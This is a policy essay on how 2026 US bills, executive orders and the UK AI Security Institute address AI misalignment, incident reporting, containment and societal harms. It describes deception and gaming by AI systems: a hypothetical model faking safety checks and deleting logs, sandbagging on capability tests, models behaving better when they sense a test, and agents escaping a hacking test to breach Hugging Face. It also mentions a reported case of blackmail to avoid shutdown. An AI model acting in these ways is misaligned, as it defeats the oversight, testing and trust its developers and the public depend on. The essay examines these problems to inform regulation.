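On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, and CAISI changed its name again, to CAISSI. Its stated task is still to evaluate capabilities that may pose risks to national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

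### A deceptive model with a modest score

Suppose a developer's new model scores 40 on the NSA's benchmark, where the cutoff is 70. (Both numbers are invented because the real ones are classified.) During routine testing, the developer notices that the model has been skipping safety checks, claiming to have run them, and deleting the log entries that would have exposed this.

Under the order, the developer doesn't have to tell anyone. If it asks whether the model qualifies as a covered frontier model, officials run the cyber benchmark, get a score of 40 and reply that it doesn't. No access period follows, so the developer could release the model the next morning. Section 3 doesn't require the developer to mention the deleted logs, or officials to ask about the model's behavior.

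Section 4 of the order comes closer to dealing with an AI system's conduct. It tells the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing computer-crime laws against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Ropes & Gray advises companies to consider whether their own agents' behavior could expose them to such charges. But if a model deleted its developer's logs during a test, the developer would probably not be guilty of a crime, and any prosecution would come after the deletion.

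The 2024 bill would have covered the model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have submitted its evaluation, and the office could have spent 90 days on a review. If the model did not help with weapons or hacking, the office would have had to let it go ahead. The FRONTIER Act's incident rules, by contrast, might require the developer to report the deception.

The deception also casts doubt on the score of 40. A model that lies about its safety checks might also hide how well it can hack, which researchers call sandbagging. If it could break into 80 networks but deliberately failed at half of them, officials would record 40 and let through a model the order is supposed to catch. A good test for deception would therefore make the cyber benchmark more reliable, even for an official who cared only about hacking.

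### Capability and propensity

There is a serious case for limiting tests to cyber and weapons capabilities. A biological attack or a shutdown of hospital networks could kill many people who never chose to use AI. Officials can also measure these capabilities fairly objectively, by counting the networks a model breaks into or the laboratory steps it helps someone complete. And the government has experts in these subjects, including NSA staff for network intrusions and Energy Department staff for nuclear weapons.

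Even some critics of the August framework accept much of this. De Mooy concedes that reviewing models with advanced cyber skills before release is reasonable, because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. She objects to the lack of public criteria. Export rules, by contrast, have long included public limits, such as the bit length of encryption, even when the government kept its assessment methods classified.

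A narrow test also gives officials less room for abuse. Conner worries that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. Officials could justify such demands more easily under a mandate to prevent harm to society than under a mandate to measure hacking skill.

The main weakness of a capability score is that it measures what a model can do when someone tells it to try. It doesn't measure the model's propensity, meaning how often it would do the same thing uninstructed. For harm that a model causes on its own, the expected number of successful attacks is roughly

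N × p × s,

where N is the number of tasks the model performs, p is the chance that it attempts an attack during a task, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A cyber benchmark estimates only s.

Suppose model A attempts an attack once in a million tasks and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, while model B attempts one every thousand tasks and succeeds in 30%. Over a million tasks, A would carry out 0.9 successful attacks on average and B would carry out 300. A cutoff at a 70% success rate would send A for review and let B through.

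When a criminal uses the model, it is the criminal who attempts the harm, so p hardly matters. Capability tests are therefore well suited to misuse, which is only one of the three kinds of risk in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Conner summarizes the other two as malfunctions, including loss of control, and systemic risks, such as mass job loss.

A capability score is of some use even for misaligned models. A model that can't hack won't hack anyone, however much it tries, so a low score does limit one kind of damage. A cyber benchmark might well have flagged the models behind the July break-in, but it could not have predicted what their agents would do. Only some of the agents joined the attack, and Hugging Face attributed the hacking to two OpenAI models, as Mitchell reported. Agents with the same capabilities therefore behaved differently, unless all the agents running on one model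 joined and all those on the other stayed out.

Propensity is harder to test than capability because it can change with the instructions, the available tools and the model's prediction of whether it is being observed. That is a reasonable argument for testing cyber skill first, but the government can no longer easily claim that propensity is outside its expertise. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system is the target.

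ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI developed the practices with the other two agencies, drawing partly on its own tests of frontier models. All three agencies also have a role in the order's benchmark and could in principle add a test of uninstructed behavior to their reviews. But the October document only advises developers and doesn't change the order's threshold, so the model with a score of 40 would still go unreviewed.

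## Where misalignment is left out and where it gets in

Misalignment fits awkwardly into a security rule, partly because it can arise without an adversary. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank in Washington, describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects. People watched the arm through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to succeed. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it were grasping, though nobody had tampered with it. If a military planning model went wrong in the same way, the results could be very serious, but no foreign government would be responsible.

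If a model were misaligned, the fault would lie with its developer, which is usually an American company. The provisions on theft treat that company as a victim, and the Pentagon wants to buy its models. A rule on misalignment would have to put duties on the company that the rest of the bill protects.

There are also no agreed tests for misalignment, so Congress can't easily write a cutoff like the one for hacking skill. One reason is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, according to CNAS. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more.

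Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.5% of the tasks it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 10% of tests, testers will see misbehavior in about 4.6% of all tests. If a later version recognizes 80% of tests, they will see it in only 1.4%, although the model behaves no better in actual use.

A badly designed test could make the problem worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can sometimes catch them planning to deceive the user. If the government rejected every model whose reasoning contained such plans, developers would have an incentive to train the plans out of the text, which might hide the deception without removing it. A test that failed a model for any deceptive answer would also exclude models the military wants, which can keep secrets and help mislead an enemy.

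These difficulties are mainly a problem for thresholds. A duty to report misbehavior doesn't require an agreed test, because the developer only has to tell someone what it has found. Several of the proposals that do cover misalignment are therefore reporting rules.

### Section 1535 and Apollo's seven provisions

The fiscal 2026 defense act contains the main enacted counterexamples. Section 1535 orders the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which must prepare policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those approaching artificial general intelligence. The policy must cover how the Pentagon would evaluate, adopt and govern these systems and reduce their risks.

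The committee must also write a strategy for overseeing advanced AI. It has to identify safeguards that keep humans making the decisions and consider whether people could override a system through technical or other controls. Being unable to override a system is loss of control, which can happen without an enemy, so Congress has addressed that problem in a defense bill. But the safeguards only have to preserve human decision-making "to the extent practical", which would let the committee decide that human approval is too slow for some missions. Section 1535 requires planning by the Pentagon and places no requirements on private developers.

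Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) lists six provisions of the act besides section 1535. Sections 1512 and 1513 are on securing the Pentagon's AI, section 1533 is on assessing models, and sections 6601 and 6603 are on theft and on testing standards for the intelligence agencies. Section 224 allows the Pentagon to set up research institutes that could design tests for military AI. Apollo tests whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue their own aims. It published this preliminary reading two days after the House passed the bill.

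The Congressional Research Service's summary of the act suggests that two sections cover a model's own conduct. Apollo's list is much longer, mainly because it includes rules against attackers. Apollo argues that someone could deliberately cause misalignment by poisoning a model's training data, so a rule against poisoning would also be a rule against misalignment. This is true, but such a rule still targets an adversary. It doesn't help with a model like the robotic arm, which went wrong without anyone's interference.

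The other provisions leave a lot of discretion to the officials who carry them out. Section 6603, for example, requires testing standards for "trustworthiness", which Apollo reads as an opening for tests of misaligned behavior. It recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies add tests for scheming to their normal testing of equipment and set an acceptable failure rate in advance. If a test plan allowed one deceptive act in 1,000 tasks and a model committed five, the Pentagon could refuse to buy it. But nothing that Apollo quotes from the act requires such a test, and Apollo claims only that the provisions have "high potential". Apollo also has an interest in the result, since it does this kind of testing itself.

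### The CNAS argument

In March 2026, CNAS made the fullest case that misalignment is a national-security problem in its own right. The Pentagon has long worried about unreliable software. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error through the program's rules, but they can't do that with a modern AI model, whose behavior comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers.

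CNAS argues that misalignment is worse than ordinary unreliability. Better technology will improve a targeting system that is merely inaccurate, but it will help one that has learned to pick the wrong targets hit more of them. Such a system may also do well in every test and fail only in the field, when what it learned leads it to do something its operators didn't want. Its errors may also add up, because they all push in the same direction.

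CNAS thinks war makes these failures more likely because it puts models in situations they weren't trained for, and because the enemy tries to create more such situations. The paper also raises the possibility that military models could learn to turn on their operators from the many stories in which military AI does so. There is some evidence that models pick up misbehavior from stories about misbehaving AI.

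The policy argument starts from how agencies now manage the danger, which is to limit what a model can see and do. For instance, they might keep a hacking model in an isolated environment with a human watching. As models improve, these limits sacrifice more usefulness, because a better hacking model can do more with access to the open internet. At some point, lack of trust will hold back the use of AI more than lack of ability, and the country with models it can rely on will have the advantage. This argument might persuade an official who doesn't care about AI safety for its own sake. Defense Secretary Hegseth's strategy accepts imperfect alignment in exchange for speed, while CNAS argues that poor alignment will eventually slow adoption.

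CNAS concedes some weaknesses in the evidence. In one well-known experiment, leading models regularly blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, but the scenario was contrived. By early 2026, researchers had seen worse misalignment in experiments than in ordinary use, and they had done little research on whether military settings change how models behave.

CNAS's recommendations are narrower than its argument. It wants government security teams to simulate what a misaligned model with access to email or code could do, and to check whether the controls catch it. It also wants agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that a single flawed model can't compromise everything, and CAISI to study alignment. In each case the government acts as a customer, a tester or a funder of research. A developer that sold nothing to the government would have no new duties.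 So even experts who bring misalignment fully into the security frame tend to treat it as a defect in something the government buys.

### Bills from before the July breach

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) follows the same logic but would impose a duty on developers. Companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon would have to report certain incidents under a clause in their contracts. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the bill on June 2, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

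The bill would require a contractor to report theft of model weights, a standard security concern, within 72 hours. Unusually, its definition of theft includes cases in which a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate" the weights, meaning that it tries to copy them out. This is probably the easiest way to get misalignment into a security rule, because the duty to report theft already exists and only has to be extended to cover theft by the model itself.

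Another category, "materially concerning" behavior, includes deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorized autonomous action, automated research toward more powerful AI, and new abilities in hacking or weapons. The contractor would have seven days to report any such behavior it had not already disclosed to the Pentagon. S. 4656 therefore covers more kinds of misconduct than the FRONTIER Act, which counts deception only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

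The reporting clause covers any model the contractor develops, so on a literal reading a company that sells the Pentagon one model would also have to report on its private work, such as an unreleased research model. But the duty depends on the contract, so it can end when a company falls out with the Pentagon, even though the company's models are as dangerous as before. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the Pentagon signed new AI agreements with eight companies in May and left out Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models.

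The House version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill applies to fewer organizations. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, section 1501 would create a Pentagon program to report, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program would cover incidents at any stage from development to operation, but only in AI systems within the department. The committee paired the program with a framework for deploying new models faster.

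In June, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered an amendment to that bill. The amendment would protect companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI risks or jointly delay a model for safety reasons. Without this protection, two rivals that agreed to hold back their models for three months might look like a cartel. Companies that wanted to coordinate a delay would first have to notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission and, if sued, would have to prove they had acted in good faith.

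Latta's definition of an "artificial intelligence security risk" covers weapons and Chinese theft, but also AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down, including through deception. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, it has no threshold for deaths or damage, so the security amendment defines loss of control more broadly than the public-safety bill does. However, the amendment only permits companies to cooperate, and a company that preferred to release its model early could ignore it. The Rules Committee may also have blocked the amendment, as it did hundreds of others.

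Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a much stronger bill in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department, which runs the nation's nuclear-weapons laboratories. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would examine both the risk of losing control of a model and the risk that adversaries turn one into a weapon. The bill bans deployment to enforce participation, so a developer that took part could apparently release a model that did badly in testing. Even so, the bill shows that legislators can assign testing for misalignment to an agency with a security role and still bind the whole industry.

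Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, followed in June 2026 with a reporting bill. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the bill would give developers of the most capable models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model that tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. Moran cited both national security and public safety as reasons for the bill.

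| Measure | Status | Binds developers without defense contracts? | Action or study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | Enacted | No | Study and policy planning by the Pentagon |
| S. 4656 | Referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee | No | Action: contractors report incidents |
| Section 1501 of the House fiscal 2027 bill | Passed by the House, not enacted | No | Action: the Pentagon tracks its own incidents |
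| Latta amendment | Offered in June 2026, adoption uncertain | No, it only permits cooperation | Neither |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced, not enacted | Yes | Action: mandatory testing |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced, not enacted | Yes | Action: developers report incidents |

Security legislation thus covered misalignment before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The only enacted measure in the table orders a study, and both bills that would bind developers in general are separate from the defense bill. House and Senate staff were still negotiating the fiscal 2027 defense bill in mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that if Congress doesn't pass a final version before January 3, 2027, both chambers' bills expire and new committee leaders start again.

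### The Hugging Face breach

The breach in July gave Congress a much clearer example. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full skill in a hacking test, and the agents got out of the isolated test environment. According to a summary of the outside investigation in Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, no human had approved the agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the agents recognized that it was outside their assignment. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, adds that the breach affected a customer of a second company, Modal.

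AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* recounts that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and referred it to law enforcement before learning that it came from a test. Until then, it looked to the company like an ordinary cyberattack. OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive somewhat differently. OpenAI said they were after the answers to the test, while METR emphasized their interest in the scorer.

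Branch blames OpenAI's decisions, including its decision to run the test without the safeguards, and argues that Congress should replace voluntary practices with enforceable standards. He holds the developer responsible for the hazard, which the theft provisions do not do.

### What Congress proposed afterward

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21. Two days later, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) both presented the bill as a response to the breach. The breach probably helped an existing idea more than it created a new one, since the bill followed so quickly and Moran had introduced his reporting bill the month before.

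The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the three steps after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators find out why the model misbehaved.

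The bill would give a security department power over an American company because of what the company's own model might do. This widens the security frame more than anything in the fiscal 2026 defense act. But the bill excludes structured tests, which is unfortunate because it would leave out the breach that made the bill newsworthy.

The Senate moved more slowly. On July 29 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, postponed a markup of AI bills because senators had no bipartisan agreement, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a bill about catastrophic risks. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care that would require frontier developers to design their products to minimize such risks and to submit to federal assessments.

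AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects that these remedies don't address what went wrong. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, and the test environment had a flaw that let the agents out. An annual audit or a federal assessment might never cover how the company builds its test environments. The criticism seems right about the details but too strong as a general claim, because a duty to minimize catastrophic risks could well include a duty to contain a model during tests, depending on the regulator.

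Representative Suhas Subramanyam's containment proposal addresses the criticism more directly. Kelley reported that in August he wanted to add it to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a markup in September. Because the FRONTIER Act is a public-safety bill, the proposal is evidence that the breach widened that bill's agenda, but it is little evidence about security bills.

The Common Dreams article suggests that containment rules could base safeguards on what an agent has permission to do. An agent that only summarizes memos would need few safeguards. One that can log in to other companies' systems or run code would need an isolated environment, limited passwords, complete records and human approval for important actions. Officials could check these things without agreeing on a test for misalignment, because they would be inspecting the agent's permissions, not its intentions. Containment therefore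 suits a security agency better than alignment does, since limiting access is already a large part of such agencies' work.

### Wider frame or more cyber duties?

The security bills that followed in the autumn were mostly narrower. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would replace the executive order's voluntary access with mandatory NSA review before deployment, and developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the reviews would cover capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Like the unsuccessful 2024 bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department, the bill would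 considerably strengthen the government's powers but keep a short list of hazards.

In November, House Republicans also introduced four cybersecurity bills, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One would help federal agencies find the AI agents on their networks, limit each agent's access and shut it off if necessary. These controls would work just as well against a misaligned agent as against a hijacked one. Yet the sponsor, Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, described every agent as "a new potential target for adversaries". He was focused on protecting agents from outsiders, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked a third party four months earlier.

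Another of the four bills, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. If something like the July breach happened again, the board could examine why the agents attacked and might conclude that misalignment was the cause. It could make recommendations but could not regulate anyone. The other two bills concern the Department of Homeland Security's responsibility for the technology sector and the hiring of AI specialists.

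The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) is the main exception. Gillibrand introduced it on September 29 with Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, it would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to report past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. They would also have to report worrying conduct within seven days of discovering that it was material.

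The reporting system in S. 5601 grew out of S. 4656, so comparing the two bills shows what changed as the framing focused more on adversaries. The later bill's title refers to insider threats. Banks told Vincent that the bill would help stop adversaries from stealing technology, while Gillibrand complained of a lack of guardrails. The duty to report a model's own conduct remained and gained a Republican sponsor, which counts against the claim that security framing removes misalignment from a bill. But both versions began as bills about the Pentagon's suppliers, and neither applies to a developer without defense business.

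A law like S. 4656 might have made a difference in July. OpenAI was among the companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, and it identified its agents' likely role on July 20. If its model qualified, OpenAI would have had until July 27 to report unauthorized autonomous action, even though the agents had stolen no weights and no foreign government was involved.

The breach seems to have widened the security frame only a little. Of the seven post-breach security bills discussed here, only the AI Kill Switch Act and S. 5601 would put duties on developers because of how their models behave. The duties in S. 5601 largely come from a bill that Gillibrand had introduced in June, so few of them can be attributed to the breach. The other five bills deal with hacking, weapons and the government's own defenses. The sample is small and incomplete, but it fits the pattern of the earlier texts, in which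 security rules cover misalignment mainly when the government is the customer.

The defense bill's response is even weaker. If negotiators keep section 1501 in the fiscal 2027 act, the Pentagon will have to track incidents in its own AI, but the section will not require OpenAI to report another breach like the one in July.

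## How harms to society drop out

Security bills that cover misalignment usually do so through incident reporting. This works badly for harms to society, which seldom occur as distinct incidents. For example, an employer's software may rank applicants unfairly month after month (discrimination), or an agency may use a model to read millions of people's messages (surveillance). A chatbot may exploit lonely users to sell them things or change their votes (manipulation), and a company may replace its translators with a model (loss of work).

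### No attacker, scattered victims, and the state as a source

According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), English speakers use "safety" for preventing harm in general and "security" for protecting against attack. Checking a wing for cracks is aviation safety, and checking bags for explosives is aviation security. Discrimination by a hiring model is more like a cracked wing, because it can cause harm without an attacker.

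Manipulation fits easily into a security bill when there is an attacker. The fiscal 2026 defense act expands the intelligence agencies' annual reports on the Chinese Communist Party's influence operations in the United States. Those reports could cover Beijing's use of chatbots to sway American voters, but they would not cover an American lobbying firm's use of the same chatbots.

The victims are also hard to find. Suppose a hiring model lowers the chance of an interview by two percentage points for a million applicants. About 20,000 people lose an interview, but no one can tell whether they are one of them. A senator can point to a stolen model or a hospital network that went down, but could show this harm only with a statistic, and only if somebody had collected the data.

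Surveillance is the most awkward of the four harms for a security bill to address, because the government often carries it out. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025), a commentary on the fiscal 2026 act, describes intelligence agencies using AI to search social media for threats and to draw conclusions about people's relationships, movements and political views. Toh is a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil-liberties group. The agencies buy AI for these uses, so limiting them would restrict the same agencies that the bill funds and equips.

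### The renaming of the UK institute

Britain is the clearest case of a changed mandate. Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and Sunak's description of its task included "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Such harms were never its main work, and Meyer (2025) describes them as a partial focus, alongside weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent system.

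On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. This idea of security is broader than the usual American one because it covers ordinary crime as well as threats from foreign adversaries.

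Kyle gave the reasons for dropping bias in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He argued that the institute's staff were scientists working on the most serious risks, and that politicians should decide what counts as discrimination. He kept loss of control in the remit and called it potentially catastrophic. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his own department was dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge program.

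Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics.

In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) raised a different concern about the institute's plan to work with the Ministry of Defence's science organization. She feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would clear models for military use before they were ready, a risk that should trouble even someone who cares only about security.

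### What the institute has studied since

Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The institute's publications largely support both claims. None of the titles or summaries on its blog, which goes back to February 2024, mentions bias or discrimination, either before the renaming or in the 20 months after it. The renaming seems to have removed a promise to study bias more than an existing program, but a promise has some value because critics can hold a government to it.

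The AI Security Institute has kept working on misalignment, with tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, and it still studies some harms to society. Its *Navigating the uncharted* introduces a societal resilience team whose priorities are overreliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud, and instability in financial markets. The team is also interested in the labor market. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* presents the institute's research with nearly 100,000 participants, including evidence that people can seek more and more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

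Its best-known work of this kind is on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had been paid to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

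The AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. That limits how far the result applies to a doorstep conversation, but a chatbot in real use isn't held to human length and speed. In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

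Persuasion is not always manipulation. The AI was told to persuade people by providing information, and a charity appeal may be honest. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that elections and lobbying could come to depend on who has the best AI, a danger that could arise without a foreign power. They also mention that a misaligned model could win over the people who audit it. A security institute can therefore choose to study manipulation, and may have a security reason to.

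The study of AI's effects on work has partly moved out of the AI Security Institute. The institute's *AI and the future of work* reports a pilot trial in which 500 people did office-type tasks, some with an AI model and some without. Those with the model earned 61% more points per minute. The report describes this as a gain in productivity, but the trial didn't measure whether an employer would then need fewer people. That question now falls to the AI Economics Institute, a separate body described in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). It studies jobs, growth and whether the gains from AI are broadly shared, and it took over the Future of Work Unit, which the pilot had served. It advises ministers and does not set policy.

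Kyle's old department, which was supposed to look after bias, lasted only 17 months after he gave that assurance. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved it and split its functions three ways, according to the Institute for Government. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy moved to the center of government, along with responsibility for dealing with the AI Security Institute. The fairness programs may well have survived the move.

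### Fairness tests for American spies

American security law does contain rules on fairness, and the most important are in the intelligence part of the fiscal 2026 defense act. In the U.S. Government Publishing Office's text, section 6602 requires the head of every intelligence agency to evaluate the AI the agency buys or builds, including its fairness, transparency and lawfulness. Section 6603 requires common standards for testing models on the same qualities in typical uses such as machine translation and object recognition. Section 6603 also extends the agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models they run on classified networks.

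Such a test could matter a great deal to the people under surveillance. Suppose a translation model wrongly marks 1% of harmless English messages as threatening, but 4% of harmless Arabic ones. If an agency runs 100,000 harmless messages in each language through the model, 1,000 English messages and 4,000 Arabic ones will be falsely flagged. A fairness benchmark would reveal the gap. Congress did not specify how big a gap is acceptable or require an agency to stop using a model that does badly.

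These sections govern the agencies' own use of AI. Section 6603 states that its new requirements do not affect any department outside the intelligence community. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies it as applying mainly to government. If a commercial model failed the fairness test, its developer might lose an intelligence contract but could still sell the same model to employers. The developer might fix the model for all its customers to keep the contract, but the act would not require it to.

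The same part of the act mentions discrimination once more, in Section 6307, which bars the intelligence agencies from spending money on practices that discriminate for or against anyone. The section doesn't mention AI, but it would presumably apply to an agency that used a biased model to hire people. It adds little to existing law, because it defines discrimination as whatever the Constitution, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and other federal laws already prohibit.

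Toh welcomes sections 6602 and 6603, mainly because they establish that Congress, and not only the president, can set rules for AI in national security. But he calls their framework "threadbare" compared with guidance that the Biden White House issued in 2024. That guidance named risks such as unlawful discrimination and gave agencies ways to reduce them, such as independent reviews and whistleblower protection. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* adds that the earlier framework listed prohibited and high-risk uses of AI, while the act doesn't call for such a list. However, agencies had wide discretion to waive the older rules, which was a serious weakness.

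Toh's criticism of section 1513, which covers protecting the AI that the Pentagon buys, shows how a security rule can miss a privacy problem in its own subject. The section deals with the theft of training data, but someone with access to a model can sometimes reconstruct personal data it was trained on. Toh worries equally that adversaries and American intelligence agencies could do this. A rule against theft wouldn't stop the agencies, because they would have lawful access to the model.

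Toh also finds one clause strange. Section 6603 does not authorize intelligence officers to make a company alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". He connects this clause with President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which he expects to discourage companies from testing for bias. He doubts that the clause would stop an agency from demanding such tests, since they can make a model more accurate.

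Criticism continued with the next year's bill. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the fiscal 2027 act to require the Pentagon to uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. Like Representative Foushee's June amendment on domestic surveillance, the proposal concerns what the military does with AI. Even the critics mostly want a defense bill to restrain the government and leave commercial developers to other laws.

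### Catastrophe or security?

Public-safety rules leave out most of these harms too, because they focus on catastrophe and so exclude harms that are too small or too spread out. A security focus instead leaves out harms that no adversary causes.

| Hazard | Fits a focus on catastrophe? | Fits a focus on security? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes | Yes |
| A model escaping control and killing many people | Yes | Sometimes |
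| A Chinese model on Pentagon computers | Usually not | Yes |
| A foreign campaign to manipulate voters | Usually not | Yes |
| A biased hiring model | No | No |
| Mass job loss | No | No |

The security frame explains very little about hiring and jobs. Surveillance is similar, since both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude risks from lawful federal activity. The frame does change how manipulation is treated, by making the treatment depend on who is behind it.

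National-security framing may also lead governments to explicitly exclude harms they would otherwise have left unmentioned. The 2024 bill for an AI review office barred the office from requiring tests for anything beyond weapons and cyber risks, and the British government announced that its institute would not focus on bias. Staff at a body with a vague mandate can take up a neglected harm when evidence appears, as the UK institute did with emotional dependence, but they can hardly start a program on something a minister has publicly ruled out.

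The British case is ambiguous evidence even for that, because Kyle gave reasons unrelated to adversaries. He wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks, meaning catastrophes, and to keep scientists out of political arguments. The government was also promoting AI as a source of growth. A public-safety institute under the same minister might also have dropped bias from its remit. In the United States, the change in CAISI's mandate four months later also combined security with commerce.

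### The case for leaving these harms to other laws

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would leave discrimination to other laws, and they have a good argument for doing so in hiring. The Civil Rights Act applies whether a manager or a model ranks the applicants. The employer knows the software is being used for hiring, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not. A hiring program may also need only a tiny fraction of the 10^26 operations that make a model "frontier", so a frontier rule would miss most of the hiring software that discriminates.

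This argument is weaker where many employers depend on one developer. If 500 companies screen applicants with the same model, a person it ranks unfairly may be turned away by all 500, and each company can say it merely bought a standard product. The developer is best placed to find the flaw, so it would make sense for developers to have a duty to test for it alongside the employers' duties, though not necessarily in a security bill.

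Existing law covers the other harms less well. Consumer law forbids deceptive selling, but it doesn't stop a political campaign from using a very persuasive chatbot that tells the truth. Labor law gives workers some protection when they lose their jobs, but it generally lets an employer replace them with software. Taxes, training and unemployment insurance are probably better responses to job loss than any rule about models.

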